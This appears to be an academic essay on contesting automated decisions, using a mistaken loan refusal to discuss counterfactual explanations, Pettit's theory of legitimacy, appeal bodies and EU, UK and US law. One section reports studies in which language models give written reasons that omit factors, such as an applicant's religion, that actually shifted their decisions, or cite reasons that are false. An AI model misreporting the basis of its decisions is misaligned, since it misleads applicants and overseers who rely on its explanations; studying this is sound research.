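### Letting her question the model

Huang and Grote define contestability by the information a person receives, and they require only that it be good enough to trigger a review, not to overturn the decision. The German counterfactual might meet this lower standard, since a model that refuses someone for borrowing slightly less should be reviewed. But the standard helps only people who can get a review. An applicant who can't has to persuade the lender with whatever she has.

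Huang and Grote test counterfactual explanations against several ways in which a decision can go wrong. These explanations work best for direct discrimination. If a rejected job applicant learns that he would have got an interview had he been white, with everything else the same, he has a strong case. But the right counterfactual is difficult to find. Changing a woman's race alone, or her gender alone, might make no difference, while changing both would get her the interview. With two such characteristics, there are three combinations to check, and with five there are 31.

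A model can also be accurate in general but wrong about an unusual person. In one of their examples, a hospital's model predicts that a man called Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan, and vegan diets often contain little iron. But Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave patients with too much iron. The counterfactual "if you were not vegan" reveals the pattern the model relies on, but he needs to know a fair amount of medicine to see why that pattern doesn't apply to him.

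Counterfactuals are least efficient for finding errors in records. Huang and Grote imagine Aisha, whose bank refuses her a mortgage because it has the wrong debt-to-income ratio for her. A counterfactual would reveal the error only if it happened to mention that ratio. It would be simpler for the bank to ask her to check her file.

They propose that decision subjects choose the counterfactuals themselves and query the model several times. Suppose the loan scheme gives our applicant three queries, each changing one detail, without showing her the file. She first tries an income of 33,000, which raises her score to 0.82 but still results in a refusal. She then tries a smaller loan, which makes no difference because the formula ignores the amount. Finally, she tries having no missed payments, and the result is an approval. She has never missed a payment, so she now knows the file is wrong.

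She was lucky to think of it, because if she had used her last query on her employment history, she would have learned nothing about the error. She would do better to enter all her true details at once, if the scheme allowed it. An approval would then show that her file contained an error, but it wouldn't show which detail was wrong.

The scheme can't offer unlimited queries, because with enough answers people may be able to reconstruct a model or infer sensitive information about others. For a formula as simple as this one, three well-chosen queries that returned scores would reveal every weight. Huang and Grote accept that deployers must therefore limit the number of queries, even though each extra one improves a person's chances of finding a mistake.

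They also recognise that people may not know what to ask. A patient with a mysterious headache knows more about her own life than her doctor does, but may not realise which part of it matters. Like Vredenburgh, they suggest giving people case workers who know the domain and have seen similar disputes. They would also extend model cards, short documents that describe a model's performance, to list the inputs that matter most on average. Such a card would have pointed the applicant to missed payments straight away. Neither measure would reveal the second model, because her queries go only to the one the scheme uses.

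### When a language model writes the reasons

Anyone can check the loan scheme's formula by hand. But a deployer might use a language model to write its letters, or even to make the decision and state the reasons for it. Those reasons will probably read well whether or not they match what produced the decision.

Pratama and Tseng (2026), in *Accurate Ensembles, Fragile Narratives*, built a system of the first kind using 32,581 loan applications. They used SHAP and LIME to calculate which factors had affected a credit score, then had a language model turn the results into prose. In one case they audited, the text presented three of the four factors as risks when they had lowered the estimated risk. An applicant who received it would have disputed the wrong things. This was a single case with a very small language model, so it doesn't show how common such errors are. *Could Large Language Models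 work as Post-hoc Explainability Tools* (2026) reports that when language models ranked the factors behind a separate credit model without seeing any such calculations, their rankings generally agreed poorly with those calculated from the model.

When a language model makes the decision itself, its stated reasons can also omit a factor that affected the decision. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) gave seven models pairs of applications that differed in one characteristic. They looked for characteristics that shifted the decisions but that the models rarely cited as reasons in their written reasoning. They found such characteristics in lending, hiring and university admissions, and most shifted decisions by about 1.5 to 6 percentage points.

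In their loan test, Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. When religion changed the decision, the written reasoning cited it only 12.4% of the time. In one pair of applications with identical finances, the applicant's debts were a decisive problem in the reasoning for one and outweighed by good credit in the reasoning for the other. A refused applicant who read the first explanation would naturally argue about her debts. She couldn't have discovered the effect of religion from her own letter, because detecting it took thousands of comparisons. The applications were synthetic, and some of the edits may have changed more than the intended characteristic, but the results were consistent across models, so this is unlikely to explain all of them.

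Language models' explanations are not worthless, however. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, tested whether an explanation of one decision helps an observer predict the model's decision in a similar case. They measured the gain as a share of the possible improvement:

gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) ÷ (1 − accuracy without)

If an observer's accuracy rises from 80% to 86%, for example, the gain is 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, or 30%. Explanations produced gains of 11% to 37% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. Models' explanations of their own decisions also helped more than explanations by other models that had given the same answer. But 5% to 15% of explanations misled all five observers, which were themselves language models, into making the wrong prediction.

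These findings are compatible with those of Arcuschin and colleagues. An explanation can convey the main criteria, and so help people predict decisions, while omitting a characteristic that changes a few decisions in a hundred. That may be good enough for somebody trying to plan, but the complaint of somebody who suspects discrimination may rest entirely on the omitted characteristic.

A deployer can also make explanations look better without making them more accurate. Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, asked models to make a small edit to a text that would change their own classification of it, then checked whether the edit did so. Larger models succeeded more often. When the researchers first asked a model to identify the key reasons for its answer, its edits came closer to what people considered important but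 were less likely to change the answer. The texts were film reviews and pairs of sentences, so the result may not apply to loan decisions.

Some false reasons are easy to catch. Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, had small models choose between short profiles and say what was missing from one they had rejected. In about 32% of the specific complaints, the supposedly missing fact was in the profile, as anyone with the profile could have pointed out. Developers may also be able to train models to give more accurate reasons. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) describes a method that rewards a model for mentioning the factors that influenced its decision and leaving out those that didn't.

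### Choosing the convenient explanation

Even when every available explanation is accurate, the deployer usually decides which one to send. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) imagine a lender, Bob, who tells a refused applicant, Alice, that she would have succeeded with €10,000 more income and two more years of work. She would also have succeeded if she had been a man. Bob claims to prefer explanations that change as few details as possible, so he should have given her the second one, but he withholds it.

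They call an explanation cherry-picked if another one ranks higher by the criterion that is supposed to govern the choice. They then ask whether an auditor could catch Bob. In one test, he secretly avoided any explanation that mentioned sex, relationship or marital status, while claiming to prefer explanations with the fewest changes. An auditor with access to his full code would have found nothing wrong in the first ten cases but would have caught him in eight of the first hundred.

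Cherry-picking is harder to detect when an auditor has less access. Many programs search for counterfactuals partly at random, so two honest runs can give different results, and these differences were often larger than the effect of cherry-picking. Even an auditor who reproduces the explanation learns only that Bob's stated procedure could have produced it. Bob might have tried several procedures and disclosed the one that gave the result he liked. Hinns and colleagues therefore want regulators and industries to set in advance the rules for generating explanations, including the random seeds.

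Fixed rules would stop Bob, but they might not help our applicant. The lender could announce that it will suggest only changes people are able to make, follow this rule in every case, and pass any audit of its compliance. The applicant would still never hear about the missed payment, because she can't change it. A rule meant to help people contest decisions would have to require different explanations from a rule meant to give them advice.

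### What only the deployer has

The applicant can prove that she has never missed a payment, but she can't see the scheme's file, so she doesn't know that it records a missed one. The scheme also controls the model, which she would need to run again with the correct details, and it knows how it chose the explanation it sent her. Only the scheme or its developer can say whether other equally accurate models would have approved her.

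Providing all this would cost money. Freiesleben and colleagues acknowledge that lenders would have to train and check extra models, might expose commercial secrets, and would have to handle any new evidence people submitted. They reply that if a deployer can't support challenges properly, it may be wrong to automate the decision at all. Some of these measures also cost much more than others. Training a hundred models to see how many would approve one applicant would be a large expense for a small loan scheme, but sending her a copy of her file is cheap and would have exposed this mistake whichever explanation she received.

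Freiesleben and colleagues' argument works best when the lender and the applicant both want the right answer. A lender that has made a mistake may prefer that nobody finds it, and the argument leaves open who should then supply the evidence and who should mediate.

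## Can explanations limit power if no one has to answer a challenge?

Suppose the loan scheme gives the applicant a complete explanation: her file, its formula, its reasons for counting income and missed payments, and the results that other equally accurate models would have given. She soon finds the other woman's missed payment in the file and writes back with her bank statements to ask for the loan, but the scheme has no duty to reply.

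Pettit doesn't discuss such a case, but his account of legitimacy supports an argument about it:

1. Power over people is legitimate only if the people subject to it share in controlling it.
2. People control a power by challenging it only if a good challenge can change the outcome, whatever the decision maker wishes.
3. An explanation changes what the decision subject knows, but not what the decision maker must do.
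4. So an explanation alone doesn't give people control by challenge, and a power that they control in no other way stays illegitimate however well its holders explain themselves.

The conclusion leaves open whether people could control the scheme by some other means, and it doesn't imply that only a tribunal can make a challenge effective.

### The premises and the perfect explanation

The first premise is Pettit's central claim, and it applies fully to the scheme because the scheme is public. A scheme with perfect explanations is like Pettit's well-behaved committee after it has published its reasons, because publishing them doesn't force the committee to keep following them.

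The second premise combines two of Pettit's requirements. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit writes that people must be able to challenge a decision "with some prospect of success", and in *Democratic control*, Pettit (2013) requires their influence to be unconditioned. Our applicant could meet the first requirement just because a sympathetic official happened to open the post. This would not meet the second, because the prospect of success would last only as long as the official's sympathy.

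Not every challenger should win. If the applicant really had missed the payment, the refusal should stand. If she objects to the scheme's policy, a bank statement can't settle the matter. In that case, a good challenge rests on reasons that people on all sides accept as relevant, though there may still be better reasons against it.

The third premise looks obvious in the loan case. A perfect explanation of a wrong decision fully describes the mistake, but the scheme could agree with every word of the applicant's letter and still leave the refusal in place, because it has spent this month's budget or because reopening a case is a nuisance.

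Pamuk describes an unusually open system, the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which a Pennsylvania county uses to score the risk that a child will be maltreated. Staff use the score alongside their own judgement when deciding whether to investigate a family. The county published its methods and much of its data, commissioned outside evaluations, and let a researcher watch the staff at work. Academics have since disagreed about whether the tool is racially biased, and Pamuk says that no process of democratic accountability has taken up their disagreement. Experts learned more about the tool, but nobody was obliged to act on what they learned.

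However, a duty to explain can change what decision makers do. An official who has to write down her reasons can't easily refuse someone out of dislike. In his 2024 handout, Pettit includes requiring agencies and courts to justify themselves among the "disciplinary" devices that constrain a government from within. He separates disciplinary devices from contestatory ones, such as protest and litigation, but still counts them as indirect popular control because citizens control the constitution that imposes them. The third premise is therefore true of explanations, but not of an enforceable duty to give them.

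This qualification does little to help our applicant. A scheme that explains its decisions voluntarily has no duty to do so, and a scheme that has the duty fulfils it by sending her an accurate explanation of its refusal, even if the refusal was wrong.

### Advice that widens the state's power

Pamuk goes further and argues that counterfactual explanations used as advice can increase the power of the organisation that gives them. She distinguishes a person's power *to* achieve her ends from somebody else's power *over* her. If the scheme tells a refused applicant that an extra 7,500 a year would have been enough, she gains power to get the loan. But she learns so little about the decision that she can't judge whether the requirement makes sense, and has to take it on authority. If she badly needs the loan, she has little choice but to comply, so the state gains a way to direct how she lives.

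Choosing which advice to give her adds to this power, because most methods produce only a few counterfactuals and some produce just one. If the designers choose the change they think best for her, they are being paternalistic. If the software picks the smallest change, or picks at random, nobody has considered her interests. She can't tell which has happened.

The political theorist Arash Abizadeh uses "empowering subjection" for cases in which people gain power by submitting to a leader. Pamuk accepts that such gains can be real but replies that "empowering subjection is still subjection".

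Pamuk asks readers to imagine a child-protection system that tells parents what they must do to keep their child or get back one the state has taken. It might tell them to keep appointments, stop drinking, get mental health treatment or move to a new home. Few parents would dare refuse, even if they saw no connection between the change and their child's safety. A human caseworker could make the same demands, but the parents could argue with her in person, and her demands would be more likely to make sense to them. Pamuk adds that when people follow an algorithm's recommendations, they reinforce its patterns and make it harder to reform.

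Pamuk's notion of power over someone is broader than Pettit's notion of domination, because it covers any capacity to change a person's behaviour. For Pettit, interfering in a choice means removing an option, penalising it, or misrepresenting it through deception or manipulation. Accurate advice does none of these. The parents are in the authority's power because it can take their child on conditions that it sets, and it could do so before it sent any advice. If they didn't know the conditions, they would be no freer and probably worse off. Pamuk's argument therefore gives no reason to withhold the advice, and she accepts that correct counterfactuals increase what people can achieve.

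An unchecked power can control more of people's lives once they know how to satisfy it. Under the "Catch and Revoke" policy, Pamuk suggests, the government might tell a student that she would have kept her visa if she had left certain phrases about Israel and the Palestinians out of her posts. Other students would then know what not to write, and the government could influence what they all say without defending its list of phrases to anyone.

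A perfect explanation would remove part of the problem, but it would not give our loan applicant a way to dispute the scheme's terms. Pamuk grants that the selection of counterfactuals need not be troubling if they could be complete, and the applicant has the whole formula. With a more complicated system, she might need an expert to interpret it, and Pamuk warns that such experts often come from the companies that build these systems and can be selective in what they tell people. The loan formula is simple enough for her to understand without one.

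### Newspapers, protests and the fear of them

A defender of explanations can reply that the applicant doesn't need the people who run the scheme to listen. If they publish their reasons, journalists can criticise those reasons, crowds can protest and voters can punish the politicians responsible. Pettit counts the media and the streets as places of contestation.

In 2020, the pandemic forced Britain to cancel A-levels, the exams that decide many university places, and the government used an algorithm to predict students' grades. The algorithm relied on each school's past results and on how students ranked within their school. Almost 40% of students got lower grades than they expected, and good students at large state schools lost the most. The government explained that it had wanted to limit grade inflation and keep the distribution of grades close to that of earlier years. Pamuk reports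 that the public could then trace the unfair pattern to particular choices. Protests followed, and the head of the exams regulator and the most senior civil servant in the education department resigned. In Pamuk's view, the algorithm had broken no law, so a court might have done less for the students than the protests did.

The students had several advantages that our applicant lacks. There were many of them, they got their results at the same time, and their complaint fitted an old national grievance about private schools. One woman with somebody else's missed payment on her file is unlikely to start a mass protest. Pamuk accepts that explanations empower the public only if there is an engaged audience, an effective way to sanction officials and a political culture in which accountability usually works.

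Pettit also has reasons to distrust public pressure. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, he gives the example of the 1988 US presidential election. Michael Dukakis, the governor of Massachusetts, had kept criminal sentences relatively light, and his state's crime figures compared well with those elsewhere. His opponent, George Bush, drew attention to a horrific crime by a prisoner on temporary release, and Dukakis arguably lost the initiative in the campaign. Pettit concludes that a commission at arm's length from politicians should oversee sentencing, because one vivid case can move voters more than statistics can.

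The same could happen with loans. A newspaper might campaign for a sympathetic applicant, or against lending public money to people it considers undeserving. An applicant with a good case but an unattractive story would then do badly. Public pressure depends on how many people care and how strongly, so it doesn't meet the second premise's requirement that the outcome depend on whether the objection is good.

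But the fear of exposure may be enough to limit power, even if nobody protests. Pettit allows for this when he compares citizens to newspaper editors. Editors have *interventional* control when they reject or amend an article, and *inhibitory* control when writers anticipate their reactions and censor themselves. Inhibitory control is narrower than virtual control, which editors have over everything they could have stopped. A government is under inhibitory control when it behaves better because it is wary of provoking a protest or an appeal.

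Explanations could strengthen this control a good deal. Suppose a wrong refusal costs the scheme £40 to correct, and £20,000 if the newspapers report it. If they report one wrong refusal in a thousand, leaving a mistake uncorrected has an expected cost of £20, so a scheme run only to minimise costs would not correct it. Suppose explanations then help people prove their cases, and one in 200 reaches the newspapers. The expected cost rises to £100, and it becomes cheaper to correct the mistake.

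I think this is the best reply to the argument, because a deployer might correct most of its mistakes this way without any appeal body. However, it makes the applicant's protection depend on how much a scandal would hurt the deployer. If journalists lose interest, or the deployer hires a better press office, it again has less to fear, and she can do nothing about it. The threat is also weaker for applicants whose stories would attract less attention. Pettit says that constitutional limits genuinely inhibit a government only if an independent and impartial court backs them. Similarly, the deployer's fear of exposure protects the applicant only to the extent that somebody would take up her case.

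### Courts and rules already in place

An applicant who can sue the scheme may not need a special appeals process. If an ordinary court can order the scheme to correct her record and decide again, the explanation gives her evidence that the court can act on. This is compatible with the argument, which concerns explanations given to people who have nowhere to appeal. But it is a reason not to demand a dedicated tribunal for every AI decision system. Pettit notes that Roman citizens could appeal against officials' abuses to their tribunes, magistrates who represented the common people, or to popular assemblies. Both dealt with much more than one kind of decision.

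Whether a court is enough depends on its powers and on who can use it. If it reviews only whether the scheme followed its procedure, it may uphold the refusal, because the scheme applied its formula correctly to the file it had. Someone who can't pay her rent is also unlikely to hire a lawyer over a small loan. Unless going to court is cheap or somebody helps her, the court does little to limit the scheme's power over her.

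Another reply is that strict rules could make individual challenges unnecessary. If public rules settle in advance who gets a loan, and software applies them to everybody, no one seems to have any discretion left to abuse. Pettit greatly values such arrangements. Newspapers give their writers guidelines so that editors have less to reject, and states can similarly *forestall* contestation through constitutional limits, consultation and independent appointments. But he presents these as ways to reduce the need for challenges, alongside the bodies that hear them.

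In the loan case, the scheme followed its rule about missed payments exactly and still refused the applicant because of another woman's debt. Following a rule doesn't correct mistakes in the facts it is applied to. And if the scheme can rewrite its rules next month, it has kept much of its power.

Even rules that everybody accepts may leave the decision maker free to follow its own preferences. *Theorems and Models in Political Theory* (Ingham, 2015) raises this problem for Pettit's model of democracy, in which a government must respect the norms that all citizens accept. Ingham points out that a student may accept the university rules that constrain a professor's grading without accepting the grade.

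Ingham then represents each norm by the set of policies it permits. In his example, a government with two citizens can choose policy *x*, *y* or *z*. It likes *z* best and *y* least.

| Norm | Policies it permits |
|---|---|
| Efficiency | *x*, *y*, *z* |
| Fair equality of opportunity | *x*, *y* |
| Difference principle (inequalities must benefit the worst off) | *x* |
| Meritocracy | *y* |

At first, both citizens accept efficiency and equality of opportunity, and the second also accepts meritocracy. The norms they share permit *x* and *y*, and the government chooses *x*, which the second citizen finds unacceptable. She then gives up meritocracy and equality of opportunity, adopts the difference principle, and now finds only *x* acceptable. But efficiency is the only norm the two citizens still share, so her change of mind leaves the government free to replace *x*, which she has come to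 accept, with *z*.

Pettit could answer that his model also requires an acceptable process for choosing among the permitted policies, and that a government that simply picks its favourite may violate this requirement. But then somebody must hold the government to the process. The loan scheme raises the same difficulty on a smaller scale. Several formulas might satisfy every agreed rule, so an applicant who objects to the scheme's choice among them can't rely on those rules alone.

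### A machine that reviews every refusal

Suppose a second AI system re-examined every refusal within an hour, and its decisions were binding on the scheme. This would help people who would never have appealed, including those who didn't know they could or who would have struggled to state their case. It might help these people more than any tribunal could.

Pettit doubts that a robot ruler could keep the law up to date. That doubt hardly applies to the reviewer, because other people make its rules. But people would still need a way to question the reviewer and decide whether to keep it, as they would with a robot ruler.

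Engin, Gordon and colleagues (2026) argue in *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* that any decision that exercises governing authority needs a structure of accountability around it, however good an algorithm's output may be. They call this requirement the "Non-Delegable Core". It implies that somebody must answer even for a reviewer that never makes mistakes. This is a good reason to put a responsible institution in charge of the reviewer, but it doesn't show that a human must rehear every case.

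What evidence the reviewer can consider and who controls it matter more than whether it is human. A reviewer that reads only the scheme's file will find the same missed payment and confirm the refusal, so the applicant must be able to submit her bank statements. If the scheme can retrain the reviewer or switch it off, the applicant has only an internal review by machine. If an outside authority runs the reviewer and the rulings bind the scheme, she has an independent appeal body that uses software. Automation could make appeals faster and easier to make, but somebody outside the scheme would still need authority over the result.

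### Who checks the reviewer?

Appeal bodies have to pass the same test. A tribunal that can overturn any refusal, but learns from the scheme only that the applicant scored 0.7, can't tell whether the refusal was correct. It could decide the case afresh from the applicant's papers, but it would still need to know the scheme's criteria. Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, accordingly lists access for reviewers as a condition of an impartial second look, along with published timelines and remedies that can correct both rules and individual outcomes. A tribunal needs explanations as much as an applicant does, and may be able to use far more detailed ones.

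Abiri uses "legitimacy" in a sociological sense, to mean people's belief that those in power hold it rightfully. An appeal body could encourage that belief without giving anyone control, for instance by listening courteously to every applicant and always siding with the scheme. Similarly, Abiri thinks bodies such as Meta's Oversight Board may make how a company moderates content more acceptable without establishing why the company should have so much power over public speech.

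A tribunal that can rule as it likes also has power over the applicant, so by the first premise somebody must control that power too. If that takes a second tribunal, the second will need a third, and so on. Wherever the series stops, the last tribunal seems to have power that nobody controls.

Pettit describes a *polycentric* system, with many centres of power and many ways of controlling them. Checks in such a system need not all come from a higher authority, so this regress is not fatal. In republican Rome, several people held each office, so citizens could get one official to act against another, and citizens ran the courts without direct control by officials. Other institutions could check a loan tribunal in a similar way. The legislature would write its rules, a higher court would correct its legal errors, and journalists would read its published rulings. Voters and courts would check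 the legislature, so no body would have to be the final guardian. The arrangement would fail if one party controlled all these institutions.

But if such a network can control the tribunal without an appeal from every ruling, why can't it control the scheme without an appeal from every refusal?

The best answer is that the tribunal has no stake in the loan, acts only when someone brings it a case, and hears both sides. The scheme has a budget and reputation to protect, and it refused the applicant without hearing her. In *Depoliticizing Democracy*, Pettit says that courts, tribunals and ombudsmen must be distinct from the elected bodies and officials whose decisions they examine, because otherwise the process wouldn't genuinely test those decisions or win the challengers' confidence. He is writing about laws and decrees, but the reasoning applies at least as well to a scheme that judges its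 own refusals.

One fair hearing before an outsider therefore provides most of the protection against arbitrary power. Further appeals may catch a few more errors, but each adds cost and delay. If the last ruling is wrong, the applicant may reasonably call it bad luck, as long as the tribunal was not free to rule against her at will.

### What an arrangement would need

The argument clearly supports an institutional requirement in the weak sense, that a standing arrangement must oblige the deployer to respond to challenges. If the deployer may ignore good challenges, applicants don't gain control over the scheme by making them.

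The argument for the strong sense, in which an independent body can overturn the decision, depends on the words "whatever the decision maker wishes" in the second premise. A review desk inside the scheme would probably correct the applicant's record, but its staff would work for the scheme, and managers could overrule them or tell them to be stricter. Somebody outside the scheme must have the final say if the outcome is not to depend on the scheme's wishes. This could be an ordinary court. It need not hear most cases, because the review staff will take more care if they know that applicants can go further. The argument therefore supports the strong sense as a backstop to internal review.

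For the loan applicant, an adequate arrangement would have these features:

- *A right to be heard.* She can submit her bank statements and her objections to the scheme's criteria, and somebody has to consider them.
- *A duty to respond.* She gets an answer within a fixed time, and it addresses her objection instead of repeating the original reasons.
- *Independence.* The people with the last word don't work for the scheme, and the scheme can't choose them, dismiss them or abolish their posts.
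- *Power to change the outcome.* A ruling in her favour gets her the loan, or a new decision on the correct facts. A recommendation is not enough.
- *Equal access.* She learns that she can appeal, doesn't have to pay a fee she can't afford, and can get help in stating her case.

A newspaper is independent of the scheme but has no duty to hear a person's challenge. An internal review desk could have every feature except independence. Equal access is probably the easiest feature to neglect, because a deployer can provide all the other features and still receive very few appeals.

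## Do current laws grant an explanation, a review or an independent ruling?

Some laws grant an explanation, some a review and some an independent ruling, but laws rarely grant all three. In the European Union, Britain and the United States, people turned down by a lender's software can usually get reasons. Fewer laws require the lender to reconsider the case, and very few let an outsider replace the refusal with a different decision.

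### American credit notices

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B, which implements it, a lender must tell an applicant its decision within 30 days of receiving her complete application. If it refuses her, it must either give its specific reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. It can't just say that she failed to reach a qualifying score. But the regulation's official commentary lets the lender name a factor without explaining how or why it counted against her.

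Even a notice with so little detail might help our applicant more than the advice to earn another 7,500, if it pointed her to her payment record. If the false entry came from a credit bureau, the Fair Credit Reporting Act would entitle her to a free copy of the bureau's report and let her dispute the entry. The bureau would normally have 30 days to investigate and would have to correct or delete anything it couldn't verify.

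The lender, however, would have no duty to reconsider the refusal after the correction. She could apply again, and she could sue if the lender had discriminated against her or withheld its reasons, but these statutes give her no general right to have a court decide whether she should have got the loan.

### The European right to an explanation

Article 15(1)(h) of the GDPR entitles people to know whether an organisation makes automated decisions about them, and to receive "meaningful information about the logic involved" and about the likely consequences for them. The right applies at least to decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, has explained its scope in two cases about credit scores.

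In *SCHUFA* (case C-634/21, December 2023), a lender refused an applicant after receiving a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. SCHUFA told the applicant in outline how it calculated scores but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that the lender had made the decision. The Court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, only the lender would owe the applicant an explanation, and it couldn't give one.

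The ruling puts the duty to explain on the organisation that knows how the score was calculated. It is less helpful to someone who wants a different result, because SCHUFA can recalculate a score but can't grant the loan.

*Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, February 2025) began when a mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract on the basis of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court held that the agency had to explain the procedure and principles it had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula or a description of every step of the calculation would not be enough if the customer couldn't understand it. An agency that claims a trade secret must show the disputed material to the data protection authority or the court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

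### When the AI Act's right begins

The GDPR's right is least useful to people whose cases an official really considered, because those decisions are not solely automated. Article 86 of the AI Act covers many of these decisions. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, it applies when a deployer bases a decision on output from a high-risk system, the decision has legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person believes the decision harms her health, safety or fundamental rights. She can then require the deployer to explain what part the system played and the main elements of the decision.

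These high-risk systems are those listed in Annex III of the Act, except those used in critical infrastructure. The list includes systems for hiring, migration control and access to essential services such as credit and public benefits. An official who relied on a risk score when refusing a benefit might therefore have to explain the score's role even though she made the final decision herself.

Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc, a Dutch research programme on algorithms and public values, argues that the right may have limited practical effect because the GDPR already grants a similar one. That is fair for fully automated decisions, but Article 86 could add more than the piece suggests where a person approves the software's recommendation.

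According to the text of the law, Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026, but it is harder to say whether anyone can use the right yet. Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, known as the AI Omnibus, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before most of the AI Act was due to apply. It postpones Sections 1 to 3 of the Act's Chapter III, which now apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products. Article 86 is in Chapter IX, which the Omnibus did not postpone. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that the general starting date remained August 2026, except for provisions with dates of their own.

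But a deployer could resist a request made now by arguing that no system is legally high-risk yet, because the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in the postponed part of the Act. The person asking could reply that Article 86 refers directly to the list in Annex III.

The deployer has a stronger argument under Article 111(2). As amended by the Omnibus, it applies the Act to operators of high-risk systems already in use before the postponed rules begin only if the systems' designs change significantly after that date. Taken literally, this also exempts the deployers of most current scoring systems from Article 86. Operators of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 at the latest. Although the right to an explanation is formally in force, many people may therefore have to wait years to use it.

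Article 86 also gives people no right to a reply if they disagree with the explanation. BEUC (2026), the European consumer organisation, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable consumers to challenge AI decisions effectively. Austria's social affairs ministry, the Sozialministerium (2025), says in a manual for businesses that people often need an explanation before they can claim compensation or go to court. But they need some other law to do any of these things.

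### Does a right to contest imply a right to an explanation?

Before the *Dun & Bradstreet* ruling, lawyers disagreed about whether the GDPR gave people a right to an explanation of a particular decision. Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi argued in 2017 that it did not. The GDPR's preamble mentions such a right, but the preamble isn't binding. The binding safeguards in Article 22(3) don't include an explanation. They include at least human intervention, a chance for the person to express her view, and a right to contest the decision.

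Other scholars, including Isak Mendoza and Lee Bygrave, answered that the right to contest implies a right to an explanation, because nobody can properly challenge a decision without knowing its basis. The EU's data protection authorities took a similar view in their guidelines.

In *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban say this debate has drawn attention away from the right to contest. They argue that the United States should adopt such a right, and that transparency supports contestation but can't replace it. They compare contestation laws by whether each sets out a detailed procedure and whether it gives a substantive standard for deciding who is right. A law that does neither lets a company design its own procedure and judge challenges by its own criteria.

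The Court of Justice has settled most of the European dispute over the right to an explanation. It found that right in Article 15(1)(h), so it didn't have to derive it from the right to contest. But it interpreted that provision by its purpose, which in these cases is mainly to help people express their views and contest decisions under Article 22(3).

The Court suggested that a company might satisfy Article 15(1)(h) by telling a person how far different data would have changed her result. Our applicant's letter does that, but it still fails the Court's test if an explanation must be good enough to support a challenge. Article 15 also entitles her to a copy of her personal data, where she could find the missed payment.

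The argument doesn't work in reverse, because legislators can grant information without any right to contest, as they did in Article 86.

### Laws that make the deployer look again

Article 22(3) of the GDPR requires the organisation that controls the data to provide the human intervention, so the person gets an internal review rather than an appeal to an outside body. Under Article 12, the organisation must tthe person within one month what it has done about the request, or within three months if the case is complex. If it doesn't act on the request, it must explain why and tell the person that they can complain to the data protection authority or go to court.

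Article 22(3) covers automated decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the person's explicit consent. When a statute authorises the decision, as is common for public agencies, that statute must contain suitable safeguards. Our applicant's rights against a public scheme would therefore depend heavily on her country's law.

If a private company had refused her a consumer loan, the newer Directive (EU) 2023/2225 on consumer credit would help. Member states had to apply it from 20 November 2026. When a lender assesses creditworthiness by automated means, the consumer can ask for a clear explanation, express her point of view, and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. Although the lender carries out the review itself, this is a considerable improvement on the American notice, because she can ask to have the refusal reviewed as well as the record.

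In November 2025, the European Commission proposed amending Article 22 of the GDPR. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it, but the safeguards in Article 22(3) would remain. The digital rights network EDRi (2026) objected that Article 22 would no longer be a prohibition with limited exceptions. In March 2026, EDRi noted in its *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) that the member states' first compromise text appeared to drop the change.

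The proposal had not become law by late October, so Article 22 still applied in its original form. The Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026) announced on 21 October that member states had agreed a negotiating position, but they still had to negotiate a final text with the European Parliament.

The UK has loosened its version of the GDPR's Article 22. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced it with new provisions, in force since 5 February 2026. Companies and agencies may now take most solely automated decisions on any of the usual legal grounds for using personal data, with stricter limits for sensitive data such as health records. But they must give people information about significant decisions, let them make representations and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. These safeguards resemble those in Article 22(3), and people must still take their challenge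 to the organisation that made the decision. The safeguards don't apply if a person was meaningfully involved in the decision.

Colorado repealed its 2024 AI Act, which would have let people appeal adverse decisions, before it took effect. The governor signed the replacement, SB 26-189, on 14 May 2026. It will apply from 1 January 2027 unless a legal challenge by xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026). The National Law Review's *Colorado’s SB 26-189* (2026) still gave that date in July.

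According to Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation*, the new law gives a deployer whose technology materially influenced an adverse decision 30 days to describe the decision in plain language and explain the technology's role in it. The consumer can ask for inaccurate data to be corrected. She can also ask for meaningful human review and reconsideration, but ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With New Framework* reports that this applies only "to the extent commercially reasonable". Reviewing a decision about a small loan may well fail that test if the review would cost the deployer more than the loan is worth. If the deployer refuses, the consumer can't sue under the new law, because only the state's attorney general can enforce it, as Lowenstein Sandler notes.

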